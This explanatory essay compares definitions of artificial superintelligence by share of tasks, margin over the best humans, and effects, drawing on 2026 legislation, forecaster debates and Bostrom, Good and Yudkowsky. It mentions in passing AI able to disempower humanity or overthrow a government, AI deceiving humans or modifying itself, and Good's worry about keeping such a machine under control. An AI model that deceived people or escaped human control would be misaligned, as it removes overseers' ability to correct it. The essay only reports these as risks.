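# Defining superintelligence by the share of intellectual tasks on which AI beats humans

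## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses humans across most or all intellectual tasks. Most people who use the term would accept this definition, but they disagree about how far the AI must surpass humans, which humans it must surpass, and on how many tasks. The same system can therefore qualify under one set of answers and fail under another.

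Suppose testers give an AI a hundred tasks, each from a different kind of intellectual work, such as drafting a merger contract, reading a chest scan, proving a theorem or planning a chemical synthesis. The AI does slightly better than the best living specialist on 99 of them and fails the last outright. Some forecasters hold that superintelligence begins when AI beats humans at a fixed share of tasks, such as 99 percent, so they would count this AI as superintelligent. The statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both asked for a wide lead over people, which this AI lacks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that US Congress members Sanders and Casar put forward in September 2026, covers any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a definition this AI easily meets. Anyone who judges by economic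 growth would have to wait to see how people used the AI.

### AGI and ASI

A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that roughly matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Its definitions also vary, and METR's *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, a briefing from an independent group that evaluates AI models, collects several. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, writing about nanotechnology and international security, described systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and that could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's own working definition is AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months.

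In principle AGI comes before ASI, but their definitions overlap, and sometimes the one for ASI is easier to meet. The common definition of AGI, as METR reports it, requires an AI to match or exceed human-level ability on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. The Sanders and Casar summary requires much the same of a superintelligence, but only over "a broad range" of tasks, which, taken literally, is a lower bar than the usual one for AGI.

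Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, attributes part of the confusion to the merging of two ideas that researchers used to keep separate. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can handle, and level is how well it handles them. A pocket calculator is far above human level but has almost no generality. The first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could attempt nearly anything but did most of it badly. The researchers who took up AGI in the 1990s expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving because, as one of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point." Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call ASI.

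Superintelligence requires both a high level of ability and wide generality, so a definition has to say how much of each is enough. The imagined AI is slightly better than the best human in every area but one.

### The five choices

A definition fixes level and generality through five choices. Authors make some of them openly and leave others to a vague word.

The task set is the list or population of tasks that count. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", which includes plumbing and nursing but excludes much of the thinking that nobody pays for. METR's definition covers only non-physical work, as does the scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, which grades AI from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". The same AI, if it has no body, could therefore do well on METR's list and poorly on OpenAI's. A definition also has to give each task a weight, and equal weights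 are only one option.

A definition also has to settle which humans the AI must beat. The candidates run from the median adult through the typical professional to the best specialist, and some authors choose a whole organisation. The top grade on the DeepMind scale goes to AI that outperforms 100 percent of skilled humans. That figure is a share of people, whereas the 99 percent in a forecaster's definition is a share of tasks, and readers can easily confuse the two. An AI that beats every skilled human at 60 percent of tasks would be very different from one that beats the median adult at 99 percent of them. The best specialist is also a different person for each task, so no single human could come close to the imagined AI's result. A leading radiologist, for example, would win at reading scans but lose at almost every other task.

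The margin is how much better than humans the AI has to be. Verbs such as "outperform" set it at zero, so any lead is enough. Even the difference between a tie and a narrow lead can matter in law. The sponsors' summary of the congressional bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance, while Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports a definition covering a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. An AI exactly as good as humans would be illegal under the first wording, but under the second it would be illegal only if it met the bill's separate test of danger.

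A definition must also specify the share of tasks on which AI has to beat humans. "Most" could mean 51%. "The vast majority" is more demanding, but by an amount nobody has stated, and "a broad range" need not be a majority at all. Giving a number removes this vagueness, though the definition may have other faults. Coverage is the share of tasks in a stated set on which an AI beats a stated human comparison. Under a coverage definition, superintelligence begins when coverage passes a fixed number.

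The remaining choice is the conditions under which the AI performs: what resources it may use, how fast it must work, whether it is one system or several, and whether humans may help. Definitions omit these conditions more often than anything else, although they can decide the result. Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's model Astra did nothing he could not do on his own, but did it faster. By that description, Astra beats him if speed counts and only ties with him if the sole measure is the quality of the finished work. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that present systems are inefficient, a complaint that would apply even if their answers were perfect. They take in the whole internet and use vast computing power, and he argues that a truly intelligent system would need far less of both.

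Help from people or other programs raises similar difficulties. Current language models call on other programs to cover their weak spots, so a tester has to decide whether to credit the model or the whole system. In the imagined case, adding a second AI that specialised in the hundredth task would give the pair a perfect score. OpenAI's charter specifies "highly autonomous" systems, which excludes those that need a person's help. Sanders and Casar are more permissive and include systems that "can easily be modified" to show the relevant abilities, so their definition counts what an AI could do after some further work as well as what it does now.

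Some notation shows how the choices interact. Let *a* be the AI's score on a task, *h* the score of the human comparison and *m* the margin. The AI wins the task if *a* is greater than *h* + *m*. If all tasks have equal weight, coverage is the share of tasks in the set that the AI wins. The AI is superintelligent if coverage is at least some threshold *s*.

Suppose the best specialist scores 90 on each of the hundred tasks, and the AI scores 91 on all but the last. If the required margin *m* is zero, the AI's coverage is 99 percent, so it passes if the required share *s* is 99 percent and fails if *s* is 100 percent. If *m* is two points, the same AI's coverage is zero. If *m* is zero and the failed task is removed from the set, its coverage is 100 percent. Real tasks lack a common scale of this kind, so an author who wants a margin also has to say what the points measure.

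### Four types of definition

Most definitions of superintelligence belong to one of four types, depending on which of these choices matters most. Details vary by author, and the entries here describe the usual form of each type.

| | Share of tasks | Wide margin | Organisations | Effects in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | A stated set of intellectual tasks | Nearly all intellectual activity | The joint work of many people | None; the test is a result |
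| Human comparison | Stated; often professionals or the best specialist | The best individuals | A company, a laboratory or a larger body | None, or the world before the AI |
| Margin | Any lead | Large | Varies | Replaced by the size of the effect |
| Share required | A fixed number, such as 99 percent | All or nearly all | Enough to do the organisation's work | None |
| Conditions | Often unstated | Often unstated | Many copies may work together | Cost, speed and actual use all count |
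| The imagined AI | Qualifies at 99 percent | Does not qualify | Depends on the missing task and on teamwork | Depends on what follows |

A definition based on AI's effects can do without a task set or a human comparison. METR's briefing gives $100 billion in profits and 10 percent growth in world output as examples, both proposed for AGI. It also mentions the related idea of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. All of these definitions require the AI to be in use, so a powerful system kept in a laboratory might meet none of them.

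A definition can also combine types. Besides comparing AI with human performance, the bill covers any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This second test is based on a possible effect, so an AI could meet it while beating humans on only a small share of tasks, if those tasks were the dangerous ones. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

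### The word in 2026

People have long disagreed about these choices. A different dispute began in 2026, when politicians and companies started using the word "superintelligence" for AI that already exists. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", as quoted by Roll Call. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their official communications. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the new name was already a technical term, and Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described the change as an effort to shift the public narrative about AI.

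The order has little legal content. Wiley Rein (2026), a Washington law firm, explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that SI incorporates the existing statutory definition of AI: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter and a program that recommends films both meet that definition. It includes no comparison with humans, no margin and no required share of tasks. Existing statutes keep their wording until Congress amends them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, a period that ended on 28 November.

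Companies have been uneven in adopting the term "superintelligence", or "SI". Meta was already using the phrase "personal superintelligence" by July 2025 (EconoTimes, *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump’s Order*, 2026), so the White House is not the only source of the trend. Moon (2026), in *AI 대신 SI*, a Korean report on October's company results, found that Elon Musk's SpaceX had replaced "AI" with "SI" in its quarterly report. Microsoft kept "AI" in its results but used "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept using "AI".

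Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September, the day after the UN speech. They used "superintelligence" for a technology they wanted to prohibit permanently, while the president used it for one he wanted the country to lead in. The bill defines the word, which matters because its ordinary meaning is changing. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, observes that courts in many countries read an undefined term according to its ordinary meaning.

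That review separates three purposes for defining AI: to build it, to study its effects on society and to regulate it. A definition that serves one purpose can serve another badly. As a warning to regulators, the review cites American export controls in the 1990s, which set a speed above which a machine counted as a high-performance computer. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so the threshold, though precise, no longer identified the machines that worried officials, and they had to revise it six times within a decade.

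A forecaster needs an event that either has or has not happened by a given day, and a label for present AI does not provide one. Under the official American usage, superintelligence would have arrived with the first software to meet the statutory definition, long before the order that named it. Forecasters who want a usable date have to fix the five choices in advance. Otherwise, two forecasters who expect exactly the same machines can name different years.

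People already disagree about when AGI arrives, even when they are looking at much the same technology. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said in 2023 that it had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Bach thinks today's machines still fall short.

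## The case for counting the share of tasks

A coverage definition replaces "most" or "nearly all" with a sum that anyone can check. The earlier example of a hundred tasks gave each of them the same weight. More generally, an author gives each task *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, so that the weights add up to 1. If any lead over the human score is enough for a win, the AI's coverage is the total weight of the tasks it wins:

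*C* = Σ *w*ᵢ · [*a*ᵢ > *h*ᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and the usual threshold for *C* is 0.99.

Suppose the list has only five tasks, with weights that reflect how much working time people spend on each.

| Task | Weight | AI's score | Specialist's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a lease | 0.30 | 84 | 80 | Win |
| Reconcile a company's accounts | 0.25 | 97 | 90 | Win |
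| Translate a court judgment | 0.20 | 91 | 90 | Win |
| Debug a payroll program | 0.15 | 88 | 88 | Tie |
| Settle a dispute between neighbours | 0.10 | 55 | 82 | Loss |

The AI's coverage is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20, or 0.75. With equal weights it would be three fifths, or 0.60. If ties counted, the payroll program would also be included, and the weighted figure would rise to 0.90. All three figures are well below 0.99, which the AI could reach on such a short list only by beating humans on every task. With equal weights, a 99 percent threshold differs from requiring every task only if the list has at least a hundred tasks.

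Coverage ignores the size of a win or a loss, so an author who uses it has decided that excellent results on one task cannot make up for failure at another. If the AI improved from 55 to 81 at settling disputes, its coverage would stay at 0.75, and two more points would then add 0.10 at once. On an average with the same weights, the AI is already ahead of the specialists, by 86.35 to 85.9, because its good results on leases and accounts make up for its failure at settling disputes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions one such average, the Legg-Hutter score, which formalises intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks.

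### Three meanings of "99 percent"

Writers on AI use figures like 99 percent for a share of tasks, a share of people, or a rate of success. An AI can reach 99 percent in one sense while scoring zero in another.

The idea of measuring AI by the share of people it outperforms comes from the Google DeepMind scale. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) grades AI by performance and, separately, by generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates the cut-offs. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, one grade below "Superhuman". Each grade has a narrow and a general version. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are narrow Virtuosos, and AlphaFold, which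 predicts the shapes of proteins, is narrow but Superhuman. The scale reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that is both Superhuman and general.

An AI graded Virtuoso beats 99 percent of skilled people, which is a long way from beating the best of them. If a country has 10,000 radiologists, an AI at the 99th percentile still reads scans less well than about 100 of them. If an AI is at exactly that percentile on each of a hundred tasks, its coverage is 100 percent when measured against the typical professional and zero when measured against the best specialist. The percentile also doesn't specify how many tasks an AI must perform at that level before the grade applies to the whole system. A coverage threshold would specify this.

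Reliability is how often an AI succeeds when it repeats the same task or a close variant. An AI that succeeds 99 times in 100 has only a 37 percent chance of completing a hundred such tasks in a row without a mistake, assuming its failures are independent. Reliability also affects coverage, because testers have to decide what counts as a win when results vary. An AI that beats the specialist in six tries out of ten on every task in the list has full coverage if it only needs to win more often than not, but none if it must win 99 tries in 100. If testers run each task once, they will get a figure of about 60 percent.

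*A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes an "AGI Score" from 0 to 100 percent, which measures how close an AI is to AGI, not to superintelligence. A score of 100 percent means that the AI matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, so an AI that scored 99 percent would be just short of AGI. The score comes from tests of separate mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, which the paper takes from a standard psychological model of human cognition.

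### The remote-jobs question

The best-known forecast built on a figure of 99 percent is about jobs. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written debate on the forum LessWrong, Habryka asked three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject in what year AI systems would be able to replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs. The three were Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. The wording came from one of Cotra's slide decks. Habryka offered it as one way to make the term "transformative AI" more precise, and none of the participants called it a definition of superintelligence.

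| Forecaster | Median in 2023 | Approximate year | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 | Little changed at first, later during 2025, earlier again in 2026 |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 | Substantially earlier |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 | 30 years away instead of 40 |

Since all three answered the same question, the tenfold spread in their answers came mainly from their beliefs about the technology. Kokotajlo thought that AI companies could get there largely by spending more on computing power they could already buy. Cotra gave that about a 25 percent chance. She expected many small delays, because the models of the time were poor at learning new things from a few examples. Erdil saw an even chance that forecasts based on computing power were missing something important, and a one in five chance that the wait would exceed 175 years. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo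 usually had a weaker endpoint in mind than she did, but she thought the shared question had removed most of that difference.

Their revised forecasts are harder to compare because the question changed. In a later comment, Erdil moved to 30 years, citing the growth in AI companies' revenue, but he was referring to "the complete automation of remotable jobs", which means 100 percent rather than 99. Cotra explained that AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on computer tasks that take a person a few hours. She gave no new median but placed herself close to another commenter, who was halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's. If halfway means the geometric mean of 4 and 13 years, as the commenter measured it, that is about 7 years.

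*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), FutureSearch's comparison of published forecasts, tracks later changes to Kokotajlo's date. He pushed it back during 2025 and brought it forward in early 2026, when every other forecaster in the comparison who changed their date also brought it forward. But FutureSearch used a looser threshold, when AI can do "most purely cognitive labor" better, faster and more cheaply than people, and its author admits that even this only loosely fits what some of the forecasters were predicting. Changes in a forecaster's date for "most" labour therefore don't show how far their date for 99 percent has moved.

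The remote-jobs question counts jobs, while a plain coverage definition counts tasks, and the two measures can give very different results. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo restated the question as 99 percent of remote *tasks*, as if the two were the same. If a hundred jobs each consist of a hundred equally weighted tasks, an AI that can do all but one of the tasks in every job covers 99 percent of the tasks. But it can't replace anyone if replacing a worker means doing the whole job. If all its failures were in one job instead, it could replace 99 of the hundred workers with the same task coverage.

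In other respects the question is easier. An AI only has to be about as good as an ordinary employee to replace one. The forecasters were also asked what AI would be able to do, and employers may take years to act on that. In the same comment, Kokotajlo said he expected AI to become capable of 99 percent of remote work first, then of overpowering humanity, then of 99 percent of all work, including physical work. He thought all three might happen within a year, but that actually replacing workers would take longer.

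### A scale with a threshold of 0.95

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) applies a coverage threshold to superintelligence. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they could use. The scale has six levels, from fixed office automation at level 0 through full AGI at level 4 to superintelligence at level 5.

Chojecki counts families of tasks. Testers group the tasks into families of at least five and compare the AI's average quality in each family with that of a group of human experts, or of the best existing automated system, working under the same constraints. They then divide the AI's lead by its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have shifted the result. The AI wins the family if this ratio reaches a cut-off published in advance. Chojecki suggests a cut-off of 2. Coverage is the share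 of families the AI wins.

This margin shows that a lead is real, but the lead may still be small. The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so a smaller lead is enough in a bigger family. Suppose the gap between the AI and the experts varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100. The AI then needs an average lead of 4 points to reach a *z* of 2 in a family of 25 tasks, 1 point in a family of 400, and 0.2 points in a family of 10,000. Someone who wants superintelligence to mean a wide lead over humans would have to add a separate condition on the size of the gap.

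To count as superintelligent, an AI must have coverage of at least 0.95 and reach the cut-off in every family. The second requirement makes the first redundant, because an AI that reaches the cut-off in all *N* families has coverage of *N*/*N*, or 1. Removing the 0.95 threshold would therefore not change which systems qualify. With 20 families, an AI that reaches the cut-off in 19 has coverage of exactly 0.95 and still fails. Chojecki notes the redundancy and keeps the figure "as a reminder".

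The definition therefore requires superiority everywhere, which matches the paper's introduction, where superintelligence means being better than humans at any task. If the rule instead required the AI to win 95 percent of families and not be clearly worse than the experts in the rest, both conditions would affect which systems qualify.

Coverage is also just one of Chojecki's six requirements for level 5. The AI must also keep improving itself without a serious slowdown, add new tools and revisions at a high rate, coordinate well with other agents, deliver work cheaply, and score far above the level at which it counted as AGI. An AI that beat the experts in every family but had stopped improving could fail to qualify for level 5, though it would count as superintelligent under the simpler definition.

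### What the number is good for

*From AGI to ASI* defines ASI as general intelligence with superhuman abilities across "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". That rules out AlphaGo, but it leaves unclear whether an AI that beats humans on 95 percent of tasks qualifies. A threshold of 99 percent settles that question. The number is somewhat arbitrary, like a voting age of 18, but everyone can apply the same rule.

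The 2023 debate shows what happens without a fixed definition. Kokotajlo described a hypothetical scenario in six stages, ending in 2026 with "superintelligent AGI", which readers could define as they preferred. The three forecasters gave their probability of AGI by 2027 at each stage. At the fifth, where AI does nearly all the research at a leading company, Erdil's probability rose from 30 percent to 95. Another participant found this surprising in someone who expected progress to take decades. Erdil explained that he had pictured an AI able to run the whole company. If it did only the research, his probability would be lower, but how much lower would depend on what AGI meant. The forecasters were now discussing the meaning of a word instead of the future of AI, which had not happened when they were discussing 99 percent of remote jobs.

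The share of tasks can also rise gradually, so people can follow it before it reaches the threshold, whereas a yes-or-no definition shows no change until it is met. Near the top, progress is easier to judge by the share of tasks the AI has yet to win. Chojecki observes that a gain of 0.05 is a different achievement at 0.90 than at 0.50, so one of his measures tracks the shortfall. An AI that starts at 50 percent and halves its shortfall every year passes 99 percent in the sixth year but never reaches 100.

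However, a rising share is only as informative as the tasks it counts. Cotra reported that AI agents had improved rapidly on tests but remained useless to her personally, and she could not tell whether this meant something was wrong with the tests.

Setting the threshold at 99 percent instead of 100 is useful because AI systems have strange weak spots. During the debate, Erdil cited reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was essentially unable to play noughts and crosses. One reader who tried it found that it played normally, while another spent an hour on it and found that it followed the rules but kept missing wins. If superintelligence required beating humans at every task, a weakness like this could postpone it indefinitely, whatever the AI had achieved in medicine or physics. The 99 percent threshold allows such a failure, but only because the task has little weight, and Erdil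 thought odd failures of this sort were a reason to expect AI to struggle when it took over people's jobs.

Counting results also requires no theory of how the AI must think. Morris and colleagues apply the same principle to AGI, judging systems by their capabilities rather than their mechanisms. This could matter a great deal for machines that reach human results in unfamiliar ways. Cotra expected that the first AI able to replace OpenAI's engineers would get its skill from vast training, much as a grizzly bear gets its skill at catching salmon from evolution, and would lack a person's ability to pick up an unrelated trade. A coverage definition would count its engineering in full, and would count its slowness to learn against it only if the list includes tasks that require learning.

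*A Definition of AGI* tests underlying abilities directly instead of counting tasks, because an AI might complete a task through "compensatory strategies" that hide a gap such as poor memory. But this approach relies on a model of the human mind, and Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a test designed to measure an ability in people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Counting the share of tasks avoids that problem, but the result depends entirely on which tasks are on the list.

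### What the number leaves out

Aguilera Briones also makes the most direct criticism of definitions based on task performance. In his framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived, he first sorts definitions by what they count: task results, economic substitution, position on a scale of capabilities, a profile of mental abilities, or efficiency at learning new skills. He then rates an example of each type as low, partial or high on five criteria. A good definition yields a test whose outcome competent people would agree on, demands breadth, is explicit about autonomy, states the standard of comparison, and keeps its meaning over time.

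Definitions by task performance receive the lowest ratings, "partial" for the test and "low" for everything else. He objects that they fix "neither battery, aggregation rule nor success condition" until someone making a claim supplies them. The battery is the set of tests, the aggregation rule combines their results into one, and the success condition is what counts as passing.

He illustrates the danger with the imaginary but familiar argument that AGI is here because AI already outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support that conclusion under a definition based on task performance, if one accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. A test of the full range of an educated adult's abilities did not support it, because the systems had serious gaps, notably in long-term memory. The argument relies on comparing AI with an educated adult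 only on the tasks that AI does well.

Chojecki's target is AGI, and his example is looser than a coverage definition, which includes an aggregation rule from the start. A success condition is easy to add, such as requiring the AI to beat the specialist in at least nine tries out of ten. Specifying the battery of tasks takes more work, but Chojecki shows what a complete specification would contain. He asks for the tasks and their families, a scoring rule and target quality for each task, a sampling method, deliberate changes to the test environment, and a record of the resources the AI uses.

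Human performance needs to be measured just as carefully. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that people attempt the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Its sample is a representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a definition of AGI. A definition of superintelligence would normally require comparison with the best specialists, who are scarcer and harder to recruit for every task on a long list.

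A few words make the remote-jobs question more precise, but it is still ambiguous. "Current" fixes the jobs as those of 2023, so nobody can later swap in easier ones. "Replace" implies that the AI works without someone doing the job alongside it. But "99 percent of jobs" could refer to occupations or to the posts that individual people hold. Suppose there are a hundred remote occupations, and one of them employs a fifth of all remote workers. An AI that can do every occupation except that one can do 99 percent of the occupations but only 80 percent of the posts.

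A harder objection is that whoever fills these gaps can influence the result. A company could pick a thousand tasks its model does well and announce coverage of 99 percent. Aguilera Briones would require the task structure to be fixed before the test, with any later change declared and applied only to future results. He also wants the public to know who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can appeal. Chojecki's safeguards, which include hidden test tasks and cut-offs published in advance, address the first demand more than the second.

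Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring himself, and he acknowledges that independent raters have not yet tried the framework. He scored the definitions on how well they would settle public claims on which laws, contracts or investments may depend. He grants that definitions tied to measurable trends are better suited to forecasting, even if they would make poor public standards. A forecaster who has fixed the five choices in advance can accept nearly all of his criticism and still use the percentage.

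## The case for a wide margin over the best people or organisations

The AI imagined earlier, slightly better than the best specialist on 99 tasks out of a hundred, passes a 99 percent threshold. It would not meet the definition in I. J. Good's 1965 paper, from which the modern idea of superintelligence descends. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which requires a wide lead in every intellectual activity.

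Good made his definition demanding because of what he thought such a machine would lead to. His argument, quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to set off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument would work with a less capable machine than the definition requires. A machine far ahead of people at designing machines could start the process even if it were hopeless at diplomacy. A small lead might also be enough, if the machine worked quickly and its owners ran many copies.

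Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, kept the requirement of a wide lead but allowed exceptions. He defines a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. "Practically every" leaves room for the imagined AI's one failure, but the AI still doesn't qualify, because a lead of one point is not "much smarter". An AI with a huge lead in science and no social skills would also fail, because its lead wouldn't cover enough fields.

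In his 2014 book, Bostrom defined superintelligence in two ways. The first definition requires an intellect to be far ahead of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". A chapter later, he wrote that superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". The second definition sets a higher standard by comparing them with the best human minds, but it covers many domains rather than virtually all. Bostrom admitted that it was still vague. He also became less demanding about wisdom, writing that an organisation that could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology might count as superintelligent even if it neglected the risks to its own survival.

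### Faster, more or better

A lead can take several forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to one chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Bostrom's forms of superintelligence correspond roughly to these.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis might be no better than a good student's, so a speed superintelligence could have a coverage of zero if tasks are judged only on quality and ties don't count as wins.

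A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and does best on work that divides into parts. In the reading guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, one person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one person at normal speed.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom illustrated the gap by comparing humans with chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants. No number of chimpanzees, given any amount of time, would produce a tax code. He suspected that some problems are beyond people in the same way, and that philosophy's slow progress might be a sign that human brains are badly suited to it.

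The strongest reason for requiring a wide margin is that an AI could narrowly beat the best people at every task on a list and still be unable to solve any problem that has defeated them. This is possible because lists of tasks usually come from work that people already do, so some person can do each task. Someone who thinks the word "superintelligence" should mark the arrival of abilities that humans lack would not want to use it for such an AI.

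### Yudkowsky's scale and his test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, grades a machine's performance one domain at a time.

| Grade | Performance within a domain |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans |
| Par-human | About as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others |
| Weakly superhuman | Better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time |
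| Strongly superhuman | Better than all humans by a significant margin |
| Optimal | As good as it is possible to be |

On this scale, a superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The "optimal" grade covers games like noughts and crosses, in which a careful opponent can always force a draw, even against a superintelligence, which never makes a losing move. The imagined AI is weakly superhuman on 99 tasks, which is two grades below the top, and subhuman on the last. The scale doesn't specify how large a "significant" margin is.

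Yudkowsky's other test does not require measuring a margin. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, the encyclopedia-like site where he set out many of his ideas, calls an agent efficient relative to a person if it never makes a real error that the person can systematically predict. The test applies to both estimates and plans.

Even a superintelligence wouldn't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if a person could foresee that its estimate would be 10 percent too high, the AI could have used the same reasoning to correct it. The prices of heavily traded shares are already somewhat like this. They are often wrong, but people who say they can reliably predict 10 percent movements a month ahead are mistaken.

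For plans, let *U* stand for whatever the AI is trying to achieve, π₀ for the plan it chooses and π₁ for any plan a person can think of. The AI is efficient if

E[*U* | π₀] ≥ E[*U* | π₁]

for every such π₁. In words, nobody can propose a plan that would be expected to serve the AI's own aims better. An agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity, in every domain, is "almost surely superintelligent", according to Arbital.

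Companies fail this test, since a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years. Those investors had a better plan than the company but no way to profit by correcting the mistake. Bostrom excluded companies on different grounds in 1998. He argued that they are not intellects and that they are worse than a single brain at many things; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

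A machine can also beat humans by a wide margin and still make errors that people can predict. Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Generalisation isn't actually that important* points out that it misjudges fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has built a defence that the stronger side can't break. It also gets lost among the alternatives in some composed problems that run for a couple of hundred forced moves, even though people can see the solution. A version without the fortress problem would probably be easy to build but slightly weaker overall, so the programmers have had little reason to build it.

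A critic replying to the Arbital entry doubts that the test marks anything important. He argues that being smarter than people in every way would be enough for many interesting things, but that almost none of them require it. In his view, neither the economic value of AI nor the difficulty of making it safe changes abruptly at that point. Another reply defends the entry by arguing that efficiency distinguishes a superintelligence from much weaker things, such as corporations, that people are tempted to call equally dangerous. Both replies can be right, because a system that passes the test is one that nobody could correct, while the critic is interested in when AI starts to matter, which may be much earlier.

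### Putting a number on the margin

Chess has had a scale for measuring leads for decades. The Elo rating, which Princeton CITP, the blog of a technology policy centre, calls the natural measure of chess-playing skill, turns the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction. If the stronger player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

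where a win is worth 1 and a draw one half.

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

A player with a 100-point rating lead could score 64 out of 100 by winning 64 games and losing 36, or by winning 28 and drawing 72, and neither result looks like domination. With a 400-point lead, the stronger player scores ten times as many points as the weaker one. If chess were one task on a list, and a win meant scoring more than half the points in a long match, an AI would add the same amount to coverage whether it led the world champion by 100 rating points or 800. Someone who wants superintelligence to mean a wide margin could instead require a lead of at least 400 points, or the equivalent in law or medicine.

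Most intellectual work has no such ratings. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by Kokotajlo's research group, instead measures AI against the spread of human ability. Its milestone for matching the best humans is called Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. Despite the name, a TED-AI only has to be "at least as good as top human experts" at nearly every kind of mental work. To count as an ASI, an AI needs a lead over the best humans that is "2x greater" than their own lead over the median professional, again at nearly every kind of mental work.

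"2x greater" could mean three times as large, but a footnote gives a formula that makes it twice. Let *s* be a person's or an AI's ability, measured in standard deviations from the median. Then ASI requires

*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × [*s*(best) − *s*(median)]

In chess terms, if the best player were rated 400 points above the median professional, the AI would need to be rated 800 points above the best player. The best player would score 91 percent against the median professional, and the AI would score 99 percent against the best player.

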